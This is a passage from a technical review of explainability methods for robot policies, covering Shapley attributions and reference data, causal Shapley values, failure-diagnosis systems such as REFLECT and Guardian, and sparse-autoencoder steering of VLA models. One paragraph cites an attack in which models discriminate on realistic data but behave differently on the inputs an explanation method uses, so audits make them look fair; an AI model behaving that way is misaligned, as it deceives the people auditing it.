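φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

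We calculate it by revealing the inputs one at a time, recording how much the expected action changes when we reveal input i, and averaging this change over every possible order. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. As in the bowl example, the attributions add up to the difference between the actual action and the average action, which here is taken over the reference data.

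For a linear policy with independent inputs, the formula becomes very simple, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) show in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Let the policy multiply each input x_i by a weight w_i and add up the results. Any input we haven't revealed takes its average value. Revealing x_i replaces that average with the actual value, and the effect on the action is the same whichever inputs we revealed earlier. So

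φ_i = w_i(x_i − mean of x_i)

A policy might compute the action 2e + f, where e is the gripper's distance from its target position and f is a force reading. At e = 0.3 and f = 0.2, the action is 0.8. In the simulator, each input averages 0, so the attributions are 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 for e and 0.2 for f. An engineer would conclude that distance mattered three times as much as force.

On the physical robot, friction in the gears leaves the arm short of its target most of the time, so the average of e is 0.25. The force sensor tends to read low, with an average of −0.3. Given the same input as before, e = 0.3 and f = 0.2, the policy produces the same action of 0.8. The attributions are now 2 × (0.3 − 0.25) = 0.1 for e and 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5 for f, so force appears to matter five times as much as position.

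Both calculations are correct. In the simulator, the average action is 0, and the attributions explain why this action is 0.8 higher. On the robot, the average action is 0.2, and they explain why this action is 0.6 higher. A distance of 0.3 is unusual in the simulator but ordinary on the robot, so on the robot it accounts for much less of the action's difference from the average. It would be a mistake to leave out the comparison with the average and conclude that "the policy relies on position" or "the policy relies on force". The weights, 2 and 1, are the same in both settings and are a better guide to what the policy relies on in general.

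*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) uses a similar example, a model that adds its four inputs. For the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, with all-zero reference data, the attributions are 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the reference data are instead random numbers between 0 and 10, which average 5, the formula gives about −4, −3, −2 and −1. The input that had the smallest attribution now has the largest in absolute value.

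Image explanations have the same weakness. A common way to make a saliency map is to cover one patch of the image at a time and measure how much the policy's output changes. Whatever covers the patch serves as the reference data. Dai and colleagues first used a blur, but found that some policies responded to the blurred patch as if it were the target. They replaced the blur with the matching patch from an average of many frames, which removed spurious highlights. An average frame from a real workbench would look different from an average simulated frame, so researchers have to choose the covering patch again for the real robot.

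Hardware also makes it hard to collect enough reference data. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that Shapley values and the rankings based on them became more consistent as the reference set grew. The ranks of the most and least important inputs were more stable than those in the middle. The experiments covered only one dataset and one model. The concern is greater for robots because successive readings within a rollout are nearly identical, so a thousand readings from four rollouts contain much less information than a thousand independent ones.

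### Two policies that behave alike in the simulator

In the position and force example, the policy was known and only the comparison changed. A harder problem is that simulated behaviour may not show which policy the robot has learned.

Suppose two sensors measure the gripper's height, and their readings, s1 and s2, are always equal in the simulator. One policy sets its action to s1, and another sets its action to 3·s1 − 2·s2. When both readings equal s, the second policy's action is 3s − 2s = s, so the two policies behave identically in every simulated rollout.

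On the physical robot, the second sensor reads 0.1 too high. This doesn't affect the policy that uses only s1, but the other policy now computes 3s − 2(s + 0.1) = s − 0.2, so every action is 0.2 too low. That policy is also more sensitive to noise. If the two sensors have independent errors of equal spread, the spread of its actions is √13 (about 3.6) times that of the simpler policy.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. Several solutions can be equally good according to the training data and the usual tests, and arbitrary choices such as the random seed determine which one training produces. The researchers trained models that differed only in such choices for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predicting patients' outcomes from health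 records. The models scored equally well on ordinary test data but performed differently when the conditions changed. None of these models controlled a robot, but policies trained in a simulator face the same problem wherever two things always vary together in the simulator but can vary separately on hardware.

An explanation method could in principle distinguish the two policies before anyone builds the robot. Suppose both sensors read 0.5 and each averages 0.2 in the simulator. The interventional version of the Shapley value, which changes one input without changing the others, gives s1 and s2 attributions of 0.3 and 0 for the simple policy, and 0.9 and −0.6 for the other. Large attributions with opposite signs suggest that the second policy depends on the two sensors agreeing. The conditional version, which accounts for how the inputs vary together, gives each sensor 0.15 for both policies,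 because knowing either reading reveals the other.

The interventional version can tell the policies apart because it feeds them combinations of readings that never occur in ordinary simulation. An engineer could do the same by adding an error to s2 in the simulator and watching the arm. So the limit applies to ordinary simulated behaviour, and deliberately simulating faults can overcome it if someone thinks of the right fault.

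The choice of reference data matters here too. When the biased sensor reads 0.6 on the robot, simulated reference data give s2 an attribution of −2 × (0.6 − 0.2) = −0.8. The change from −0.6 matches the 0.2 error in the action. With reference data from the robot, the average of s2 is also 0.1 higher, so the attribution is −0.6 again and doesn't show the bias. It is therefore better to keep the simulated reference data when looking for a badly calibrated sensor.

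In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that if equally good models can rank two correlated inputs in opposite orders, a ranking that is faithful to each model must change when training produces a different one. The only way to keep the ranking stable without being unfaithful to some of the models is to leave the two inputs tied. They checked the proof in Lean, a program for verifying mathematics, and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

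Their remedy is to average the attributions of 25 or more separately trained models. The average is useful for learning which inputs matter for a task, but less helpful for explaining a particular robot, which runs only one of those models. If retraining produces the policy 3·s1 − 2·s2 instead of s1, the attributions should change, because the robot will respond differently to a faulty sensor.

### The dispute over correlated inputs

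A robot's inputs are almost always correlated. For example, a policy may receive both an arm's joint angles and the gripper position they determine. Kumar and colleagues argue that each of the two versions of the Shapley value has a serious flaw when inputs are correlated.

The interventional version can give the policy impossible inputs. If we replace the joint angles but keep the gripper's position, we describe an arm whose gripper is somewhere its joints could not have put it. No such arm appeared in the training data, so the policy's response is more or less arbitrary, but the attribution still uses it. Kumar and colleagues cite an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits this. The attack used models that discriminated illegally on realistic data but behaved differently on the unrealistic inputs that the explanation method used, so the attributions made them look fair.

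The conditional version avoids impossible inputs, but it can give credit to an input that the policy ignores, as it did with the bowl. It also requires estimating the distribution of the remaining inputs given every possible subset of known ones. The lever policy has 20 inputs, so there are more than a million subsets.

Adding a redundant sensor causes a further problem for the conditional version. Suppose a policy multiplies two independent inputs, a and b, each of which averages zero. Each gets half of the credit. If engineers add a second sensor that always copies b, Kumar and colleagues' formulas assign two-thirds of the credit to a and one-sixth to each of the two b sensors. The robot behaves exactly as before, but the combined share of the b sensors has fallen from a half to a third.

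Some of their objections apply even when inputs are independent. When a policy multiplies inputs that average zero, every input gets an equal share of the attribution, however extreme any one reading is. An attribution can also be a poor guide to what to change. For the function 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the input x = 1 gets an attribution of +2, even though the output is already at its maximum there and a larger x would lower it. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) later showed that even exact Shapley values can give zero to an input that is relevant to a prediction and a non-zero value to an irrelevant one.

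One response is that the two versions answer different questions. Chen and colleagues took this view, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) takes it too, while noting that recent releases of widely used software default to the interventional version. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, go further and build causal knowledge into the calculation. They keep the Shapley formula but define the value of a subset as

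v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

This is the average output after setting the inputs in S to their actual values and letting the inputs they influence change in response. An input can then receive credit for both its direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through other inputs.

Their example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals. On a day in October and a day in December, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals. The interventional version explained both days almost entirely by temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December, and season influences temperature. The causal version attributed the predictions to both season and temperature, and its explanations for the two days differed.

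For a robot, the right causal structure depends on which inputs are correlated and why. Joint angles cause the gripper's position, so they can receive credit through it. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) applied the method to a physical arm, and credit generally shifted away from the distance between gripper and lever and toward the joint angles. The two height sensors, by contrast, agree because both measure the same gripper, and changing one reading wouldn't change the other. The causal version therefore gives them the same attributions as the interventional one, 0.9 and −0.6, and would expose the fragile policy.

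The method requires engineers to supply only a rough order of which inputs can influence which, and to say whether inputs at the same level affect each other or share a hidden cause. They usually know this for a robot arm, since much of it follows from geometry. This causal knowledge is also more likely than a correlation to hold on hardware. Joint angles determine the gripper's position on any arm, but a mug's position relative to a bowl changes as soon as somebody moves it. Martin and Haufe (2026) show in *cc-Shapley* that data alone can produce misleading attributions even with two inputs, and that some apparent associations vanish or reverse once the calculation includes the causal structure.

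Still, this answers only part of the criticism. Kumar and colleagues had already noted that fixing the problem would require causal reasoning, and they saw an earlier method of this type as significantly limited by its dependence on prior knowledge. The causal version also keeps the averaging. For independent inputs, it is identical to the interventional version, so it gives equal shares to the inputs of the policy that multiplies them. It also produces unfamiliar inputs, because testing the height sensors separately means letting them disagree. This can be an advantage for a policy about to leave the simulator, because sensors that cannot disagree there often do on hardware. The policy's response to disagreeing sensors is therefore worth knowing, unlike its response to a gripper detached from its own arm.

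### Telling a bad explanation from a changed robot

An engineer can find out why an explanation changed by recording the robot's inputs and rerunning the policy on them offline, changing one thing at a time. If the policy, input, reference data and method stay the same, the explanation should too, apart from small sampling errors. If the ranking changes between these repeats, the explanation is unreliable, and a larger reference set may help.

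If only the reference data differ, a new ranking can be correct, as with position and force. It counts against the original claim only if that claim didn't specify the reference data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that every study report its reference data and how it treats missing inputs, because every attribution method makes such assumptions. The survey also cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Explanations from simulation and hardware could therefore disagree just because they were produced by different methods.

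If the input changes and the action changes with it, the explanation should usually change too. The attribution for the biased height sensor moved by −0.2, which was exactly the error in the action. An explanation that stayed the same would have hidden the fault. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses shifts in attributions to monitor models in use. On a robot, the reference data and attribution method would have to stay fixed, because routine updates to either could set off a false alarm.

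If the explanation changes but the action doesn't, as with the failed grasp under dimmer light, the change is suspicious unless the policy has switched cues. Altering the cues will show whether it has. Looking at a saliency map isn't enough, as the results with the red cube show. The map highlighted the cube strongly for one Jaco policy and barely for another. Success fell by more than 70 percentage points for both, so anyone relying on the second map would have missed the cause of the failures.

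If a feature becomes active for the wrong object but steering it still changes the policy's output in the same way, the feature may only need a new name. After fine-tuning, the old explanation is unsupported until somebody repeats the tests on the new policy. When steering fails to move the arm as predicted, the engineer should compare the commands with the movement before rejecting the explanation. If the commands changed as expected, the explanation was right about the policy, and the discrepancy comes from the controller, the motors or whatever the arm was touching.

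## Explanations of small policies and task failures on real robot arms

Researchers were explaining physical robots well before VLAs became common, but until 2024 they mostly explained small policies trained for one task, or failures in simple tasks such as stacking two cubes. More recent work uses large models to diagnose failures from camera images, often after training them on tens of thousands of examples. The older studies are still worth examining closely because they are small enough to check by hand, and their designs have weaknesses that recur in the newer work.

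### The lever experiment

Remman and Lekkas taught a small arm, the OpenMANIPULATOR-X, to turn a lever from a random starting angle to a random target. They trained the policy for 1,500 rollouts in PyBullet, a fast simulator, and for another 300 in Gazebo, which is slower but closer to the real arm. They then ran it on the physical arm without further training.

In both simulators, the arm turned the lever smoothly in all five test rollouts. The physical arm pushed the lever too far in three of its five rollouts, and in one of these it then grabbed the lever's base while trying to correct the mistake. Remman and Lekkas suspect that the simulators modeled the lever's friction and dimensions inaccurately.

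Remman and Lekkas calculated attributions for every step of the first physical rollout, using the other four as reference data. The lever's current angle and its target angle mattered most, followed by the horizontal and vertical distances between the gripper and the lever. The joint angles mattered surprisingly little, given that three of the policy's four outputs move the joints. They suggest that correlations between the inputs may have distorted the result.

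Another reason for caution is that the attributions from the physical arm could not show whether the policy relied on the position of the lever's base. The arm and the lever sat on the same wooden board, so the base was in the same place in every rollout, and the policy received its position as a constant. A Shapley attribution depends on how an input differs from the reference data, so an input that never changes always gets zero. In the simulators, the base moved between rollouts, and the policy may well have learned to rely on its position.

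The study compares the policy's performance in three settings but explains the policy only on the real arm. Without attributions from the simulators, we can't tell whether the explanation changed when the policy moved to the real arm. We also learn little from the attributions about why the arm overshot in three rollouts. They come from a different rollout, and they can only divide credit among the policy's 20 inputs, which don't include friction, a likely cause.

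In a follow-up, Remman and colleagues reduced the policy's inputs to eight, ran 15 rollouts on the physical arm and explained three moments: a push, a grasp and a pull. They compared the interventional version of the Shapley value with the causal one. The causal version gave more credit to the joint angles, and this difference was clearest during the pull. There, the interventional version gave the two distances between gripper and lever more than half of the total credit for three of the four outputs. During the grasp, the causal version gave the lever's current angle the least credit of any input. The researchers found this odd because grasping a lever requires information about where it is.

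The software restricted how the researchers could order the inputs from cause to effect. They had to include the target angle in the order, even though it influences none of the other inputs. The software also treated the joint angles as a cause of how far the gripper was open, which isn't necessarily true.

Remman and colleagues conclude that causal knowledge can bring explanations closer to human intuition. Matching intuition is a weak test of an explanation, because a policy may not work the way people expect. Using a real arm doesn't help to choose between the two versions of the explanation either, since both describe the same policy at the same moments and answer different questions about it. It would have been more informative to run a closed-loop test, freezing the joint readings that the policy received and watching whether the arm could still turn the lever.

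### Orange or dark?

Sagar, Taparia and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making*, tested an explanation by changing the input, although their physical robot was a small wheeled JetBot rather than an arm. They trained a network to sort its camera images into "obstacle" and "free", using an orange box as the obstacle. When they described the training to 20 engineering students, many guessed that the network had learned to recognise orange.

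The BaTCAVe method estimates how much a concept chosen by a person matters to a network's output. The user supplies some images that show the concept, such as dark objects, and some that don't. The method records the network's internal activity for both sets and looks for a direction in that activity that separates them. The score is the share of test images for which a small step in that direction would make the network more likely to output "obstacle". Many directions may separate the two sets about equally well, so the method repeats the calculation for a range of plausible directions and reports how much the score varies.

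Darkness scored higher than orange when Sagar and colleagues had retrained the whole network, but orange became more prominent when they had retrained only its last layer. To check the result, they gradually changed the brightness of the orange box in the images and measured the network's confidence that the box was an obstacle. This is better evidence of faithfulness than the lever attributions, although changing the box's brightness also changes its contrast with the floor. The check was open-loop, because it measured confidence rather than how the robot drove. The paper's robot-arm experiments took place in a simulator.

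### Why the cube fell

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro simulated dropping one 5-centimetre cube onto another 20,000 times to learn which variables affect stacking. They randomised the upper cube's offset in two horizontal directions, the drop height and both cubes' colours, so no hidden common cause could link these settings to the outcome.

The result is a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which, with a table of probabilities for each variable. The network correctly shows that the offsets and the height affect success and that the colours don't. It divides each offset into five intervals and the height into seven, which makes 175 combinations, with an average of about 114 simulated attempts each.

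After a failure, the method searches for the nearest successful combination by checking every combination one change away, then those two changes away, and stopping at the first with a predicted success rate above 80%.

In one example, the robot releases the cube 1.5 centimetres off-centre from a height of 5 centimetres, and the cube falls. The network predicts success in 58% of such attempts. Lowering the release height to the next interval, 3.2 to 4.5 centimetres, raises the prediction to 91%, so the explanation is "The upper cube was stacked too high."

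Moving the cube closer to the centre would also have raised the prediction above 80%. The search returned the height only because of the order in which it tried the variables. The explanation also leaves out the role of chance. According to the network, a cube released this way stays on more often than it falls, so the robot might have succeeded if it had done the same thing again.

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro tested whether the network applied to real cubes, without retraining it, on two robots. TIAGo is a service robot with a two-fingered gripper, and the UR3 is an arm that they fitted with a suction gripper. The robots ran 180 trials each, trying 36 combinations of offset and height five times. The network's predicted success rates matched the observed ones with a score of 71% for TIAGo and 69% for the UR3. The two robots' results matched each other more closely, at 85%.

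In a second task, TIAGo dropped a tennis ball into three containers from a height of 40 centimetres. The network for this task was built from 800,000 simulated drops, and its predictions had a 72% match with the real outcomes. We calculate that there were 135 real drops (three containers × nine positions × five repeats). The match was worst for a plate, possibly because the real plate wasn't perfectly flat.

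These percentages describe predicted success rates, and an explanation can be wrong even when most of the predictions are good. For the cubes, the network was least accurate at the greater heights. On the real robots, success began to fall at about 2 or 3.5 centimetres, which was lower than the network predicted. An operator who responded to the example by lowering the cube from 5 centimetres to 4 might therefore see it fall again. "Too high" could still be the right diagnosis, but the suggested height would be wrong. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro did not test how often the cube stayed on when the corrections implied by their explanations were applied.

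The researchers also knew the offsets because they had chosen them. In ordinary use, a robot usually misplaces a cube because its estimate of the cube's or gripper's position is wrong. The robot would have to measure the true offset before it could look up the explanation.

*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, a review of causal methods, classifies this method as reasoning about interventions rather than counterfactuals. The network estimates how often cubes stay on when robots release them from 4 centimetres. It does not determine whether a particular cube would have stayed on if released from that height, which is a counterfactual question, although the explanations sound as if it does.

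A method that learns causes in a simulator also misses any that the simulator leaves out. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) measured how often this type of gap matters. It used explanations to guide a search for small changes that make a robot fail, then tried the changes on a physical robot. The simulator had predicted only about two-thirds of the physical failures. Another 28 changes looked harmless in simulation but sent the real robot out of bounds.

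### From sensor recordings to sentences

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro needed a new list of variables and a new set of simulations for each task. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) avoided this by turning a robot's recordings into text and asking GPT-4, a large language model, what went wrong.

The system first identifies objects, their states and their positions from the camera images, and labels any sounds. It then writes a short description of each moment when something changes. After every step of the robot's plan, GPT-4 checks whether the step achieved its goal. If it didn't, GPT-4 receives the full history up to that point and explains the failure. If every step succeeded but the task still failed, GPT-4 looks for a mistake in the plan.

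In one example, a robot is supposed to boil water. At 44 seconds, it tries to put a pot on the stove, but its gripper is empty. The history shows that at 36 seconds there was the sound of something falling and the pot was no longer in the gripper. GPT-4 correctly explains that the robot dropped the pot on its way to the stove.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on 100 simulated failures and 30 real ones. In "execution failures" a step went wrong, and in "planning failures" the plan itself was wrong. We calculated the counts in the table from their percentages.

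| Type of failure | Correct explanations in simulation | Correct explanations on real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | 38 of 43 (88.4%) | 11 of 16 (68.8%) |
| Planning | 48 of 57 (84.2%) | 11 of 14 (78.6%) |

Few other studies score the same explanation method against known causes in both settings, but the comparison does not cleanly measure the reality gap. The system received the true identity and state of every object in simulation but relied on learned detectors for the real recordings, and Liu and colleagues attribute the lower scores there to detector errors. The two sets also contain different tasks. With only 16 real execution failures, three more correct answers would have closed the gap in scores. To isolate the effect of perception, they could have run the detectors on the simulated images or given the system hand-written object labels for the real ones.

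How well a system explains failures can depend on the robot's sensors. Without sound, REFLECT correctly explained 8 of the 16 real execution failures instead of 11. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024), which presents a later system for narrating a robot's experiences, used REFLECT as a baseline but left out sound because its robot had no microphone. That comparison may therefore understate how well REFLECT works.

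Liu and colleagues staged the failures, so they knew the cause of each one. People compared each generated explanation with the known cause and voted on whether it was correct. The scores therefore measure whether an explanation identifies the true cause in the world. They don't measure faithfulness to a policy, because a person steered the arm by remote control in the real recordings.

The researchers also tested whether the explanations helped with recovery, but only in simulation. After an execution failure, a language model that received the explanation produced a successful new plan 79.1% of the time, compared with 41.9% without the explanation. For planning failures, the rates were 80.7% and 56.1%.

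### Models trained on failures

The next step was to train a model specifically to diagnose failures. Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA*, did this with a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. They took successful demonstrations in a simulator and spoiled them in one of seven ways, such as leaving the gripper open, loosening its grip partway or doing two steps in the wrong order. Since they had caused every failure, they could label its cause automatically, which gave them 49,000 training examples from 79 tasks. They report that, although all its training failures were simulated, the model generalized to real robots and outperformed GPT-4o by 10.3% across their tests.

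Later results for training only in simulation were less encouraging. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, compared several models on Liu and colleagues' failure data. AHA correctly judged whether a step had succeeded in 64% of cases, GPT-4o in 80% and their own model, Guardian, in 86%. They took AHA's figure from its original paper because the model wasn't public, so the test conditions may have differed.

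Pacaud and colleagues also trained the same model on different mixtures of data. The table shows how often it correctly judged whether a plan or a step was successful.

| Failures used in training | Simulated test | RoboFail (real) | UR5-Fail (real) | RoboVQA (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Simulated only | 82% | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| Real images only | 65% | 71% | 68% | 77% |
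| Both | 85% | 78% | 83% | 85% |

Training on simulated failures made the model much better in simulation, but it improved accuracy on only one of the three real tests and lowered it by one and nine percentage points on the other two. Training on the combined set worked best on every test. Part of this improvement may come from having more data, because the combined set is larger than either of its parts and accuracy rose steadily with the amount of training data.

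Most robot datasets contain few failures, so Pacaud and colleagues created failures from recordings of successful movements. They usually kept the recording and changed the instruction, so a video of a robot correctly opening a drawer, for example, might be paired with an instruction to do something else. These images are real, but they show a robot succeeding at a different task. The UR5-Fail test is more realistic because its execution failures happened while a policy was controlling a physical arm.

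In a closed-loop test on a UR5 arm, Guardian checked each plan and each completed step. When it detected a failure, it passed its written reasoning back to the planner, and the robot could try again up to three times. Across three tasks, the robot succeeded in 34 of 60 ordinary trials without a checker and 44 of 60 with Guardian. When a person moved or swapped objects during the task, it succeeded in 9 of 60 trials without a checker and 38 of 60 with Guardian.

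This is good evidence that detecting failures helps a real robot, but weaker evidence that explaining them does. A version of Guardian trained without written reasoning achieved 41 and 33 successes, eight fewer in total over 120 trials than the version trained with it. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Written reasoning also made Guardian's judgements more accurate, so the planner might have benefited from better detection rather than from the content of the explanation. Pacaud and colleagues did not score whether the reasoning identified the right cause.

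A bad checker can also make a robot fail more often. Without training on failures, the same vision-language model was poor at telling success from failure, so using it as the checker reduced the number of successful ordinary trials from 34 to 28.

To get more real data, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 5,202 real robot trajectories for *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* and wrote 58,128 questions and answers about them. Their benchmark requires a diagnosis and a correction, so it tests explanations on more than failure detection. They also used their model to help a VLA recover from failures on a physical robot.

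### Explanations from a robot's own records

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate explanations for a wheelchair-mounted arm that helps people with motor impairments. When a user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model searches the robot's records, which include the objects the robot knows, the objects it currently detects and the conditions each action requires.

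The robot explains itself by looking up the same records it uses to decide which actions to offer. A correct lookup therefore gives a faithful explanation even if the records are wrong about the world. For example, the robot might say it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open. A user who sees that the drawer is closed can say so, and the system will correct the record. A learned policy has no equivalent records, so it can't be explained this way.

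Besch and colleagues scored the method on a digital twin, a software copy of the robot and its records. They prepared 40 cases, with photographs from the robot's camera and a smartphone, and ran each one three times. The explanations were correct every time when the problem was a missing object, and 78.8% of the time when an action's conditions weren't met. Recovery suggestions were correct 78.1% of the time. Some errors came from obscure names in the records, such as the kitchen cabinet's product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misread as an Ikea bag. Adding a dictionary of such names raised the score for unmet conditions to 92.4%.

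The physical robot appeared only in two filmed sequences, in which the experimenters gave the commands. It answered their questions correctly in these demonstrations, but all the percentages come from the digital twin.

### Correcting the cause and trying again

The most direct way to check an explanation of a failure is to correct the supposed cause and repeat the attempt. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *Which Hand Was Late?*, did this in a simulator with a two-armed robot that has to open a locked door. One hand has to turn the key and hold it there while the other pushes the door hard enough to open it. The required force varies between attempts, and the robot can't observe it.

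In 119 of the failed attempts, the timing was wrong and the push was too weak. Bonin and colleagues replayed each one exactly. Correcting the timing alone opened the door in 3 of the 119, and lowering the required force alone never did. Making both changes opened it every time. An explanation that named only the bad timing would have been true, but acting on it would nearly always have failed to open the door.

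Some of these causes could not be identified from the recordings. On every attempt at a given door in which the hand with the key was late, the other hand pushed in the same way. Whether the push was strong enough depended only on the hidden threshold, so the best possible AUROC for detecting a weak push was exactly 0.5. A robot that allowed for this uncertainty, by correcting one cause first and both if that failed, repaired 297 of 386 failures within two attempts, as many as a robot that knew the true causes. A robot that relied on a single diagnosis repaired 211.

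The cause can also be present in a model's internal activity but missing from its answer. Bonin and colleagues asked a vision-language model whether the hand with the key had been late. The AUROC of its answers ranged from 0.47 to 0.98, depending on the question's wording. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity reached 0.99.

Nobody can replay a failure exactly on a physical robot, so a successful second attempt is ambiguous. In Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's example, the cube had a predicted 58% chance of staying on if the robot changed nothing, so one success from a lower height would be weak evidence that height had been the problem. Researchers would have to compare many corrected attempts with many uncorrected ones. Even then, the differences can be hard to interpret. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) trains robots to recover by rerunning ambiguous failures with something changed. On a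 real robot, its policy succeeded in 15 of 30 trials, compared with 12 and 11 for two alternatives, but there were too few trials to establish that it is better.

Guardian's trials on the UR5 come closest to this comparison, but they measured the combined effect of detecting failures, explaining them and trying again. A test of the explanation alone would have the robot retry after every detected failure, sometimes with the correct explanation and sometimes with one written for a different failure. If the robot recovered equally often with both, retrying would account for the recoveries.

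## Reading the inside of large robot models, in simulation and on hardware

Failure checkers such as Guardian work from camera images, so they can report that a gripper closed short of a bowl, but not what the policy was computing at the time. The policy's estimate of the bowl's position may have been wrong, or it may have issued the command to close the gripper too early. These errors look identical from outside but need different repairs. Anyone with access to a VLA's weights can record its internal activity at every step and try to determine which error occurred.

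The recordings are hard to interpret because each layer of OpenVLA represents every image patch and instruction word as a list of 4,096 numbers, none of which stands for anything as simple as "near the bowl". The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network encodes more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes parts of many quantities.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

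A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. Its encoder takes a list of activity x and computes a strength for each feature:

f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive strength. The decoder gives each feature i a fixed direction u_i and rebuilds the activity by adding up the active ones:

x̂ = c + Σ f_i(x) u_i

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise

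L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features, with λ setting the balance. Nobody has to label anything.

Suppose a layer's activity consists of only two numbers, and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can reconstruct the activity (1.2, 1.6) exactly, either as 1.2 of the first feature plus 1.6 of the second or as 2 of the third alone. Training favours the third feature alone because its strength of 2 is less than the other two features' total of 2.8. If the third direction happens to follow how close the gripper is to the bowl, the strength of that single feature now measures the closeness.

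*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses autoencoders with four times as many features as the layer has numbers. For OpenVLA, this gives 16,384 features, with about 50 active for any one patch or word. On one set of LIBERO tasks, the reconstruction missed about a fifth of the variation in the layer's activity. The missing part can be vital. When Grant and colleagues and Jin and colleagues ran OpenVLA on reconstructions, the robot almost stopped working. Ahmed and colleagues avoid this problem by only reading the features and leaving the policy unchanged.

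### Naming a feature and testing the name

Training produces features without names, so traditionally a person looks at the moments when a feature is most active and writes down what those moments have in common. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) did this with recorded robot episodes in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. For example, feature 128 in π0.5 was most active when the gripper was above an object just before a grasp.

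People naming features can be misled by accidental patterns, so Ahmed and colleagues used a rule instead. Their method, MIND, starts from a fixed list of concepts. Some describe the current state, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe the next action, such as "gripper closing next". MIND names a feature after a concept only if the concept is true at least 90% of the time the feature is active, and the feature is active at least 5% of the time the concept is true. The name must then pass the same test on episodes that weren't used to choose it.

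If a feature's name passes, the feature and the concept occur together, but the policy may not use the feature. Steering tests whether it does. Researchers either add some of the feature's direction to the policy's activity or hold the feature at a fixed high strength, then watch what the robot does. When Swann and colleagues steered feature 128 in three simulated tasks, the arm moved to the object and hovered above it instead of picking it up. When they steered a feature normally active while the robot carries something, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination.

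These attempts succeeded, but Swann and colleagues report that many features with an equally clear pattern had weak or unpredictable effects. Any large disturbance can also change what a robot does, so a convincing steering test needs to steer random features or directions at the same strength for comparison.

### "Low" and "slow" on a real arm

Häon and colleagues steered robot models without an autoencoder, partly because training one takes a lot of data and robot data are scarce. They used the fixed vectors already in the network, labelled them by the words they make more likely, and set groups of them to a fixed high weight.

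The simulation experiments steered OpenVLA on ten long LIBERO tasks, with ten rollouts per task for each setting. Steering with "fast" vectors produced on average 27.73% more movement than steering with "slow" ones. The difference ranged from almost nothing to very large, depending on the number of vectors and the steering strength. The average compares the two groups only with each other, so we can't tell from it whether the "fast" vectors sped the arm up, the "slow" ones slowed it down, or both.

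For a physical UR5 arm, Häon and colleagues fine-tuned a different VLA, π0-FAST, on their own demonstrations. In the height task's demonstrations, a person controlled the arm to carry a toy penguin to a basket 75 times, 25 each at a low, medium and high height, always with the same written instruction. The speed task used slow, medium and fast demonstrations in the same way. They ran ten rollouts per condition and compared steering against no intervention, against six randomly chosen vectors, and against adding a word such as "low" to the instruction.

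The "low" vectors produced the lowest paths and the "slow" vectors the slowest movements. Random vectors made little difference, and changing the instruction had a weaker effect than steering. But the "high" and "fast" vectors produced movements much like the unsteered ones. Häon and colleagues suggest that the policy may already treat its normal movement as high and fast. They could check this by comparing the unsteered rollouts with the demonstrations. If the arm normally moved at about the medium height, the "high" vectors failed even though it had room to go higher.

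The test was possible because the fine-tuning demonstrations varied, and some of them showed the penguin being carried low. Steering brought out that movement without any label connecting it to the word "low", which is impressive, but the test doesn't show whether steering could produce a movement missing from the demonstrations. The vectors' names are also less precise than they appear. Häon and colleagues searched for both "slow" and "safe" when choosing the "slow" vectors, and three of the six mainly favour words like "safe" and "safety".

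The speed result is weaker than the height result because the arm never executed the steered actions. We therefore don't know how the steered policy would have responded to the consequences of moving slowly, or whether it would have finished the task. The random comparison also used only one set of six vectors throughout, so another random set might have had a larger effect.

### When a name points the wrong way

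Ahmed and colleagues ran a more thorough steering test, but only in simulation. On OpenVLA, they held one named feature at a time at 1.5 times its highest recorded strength and measured how often the arm moved in the named direction. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, the share of steps in that direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Other features and random directions at comparable strength never raised it by more than eight percentage points. The two exceptions, both features for moving down, had smaller effects.

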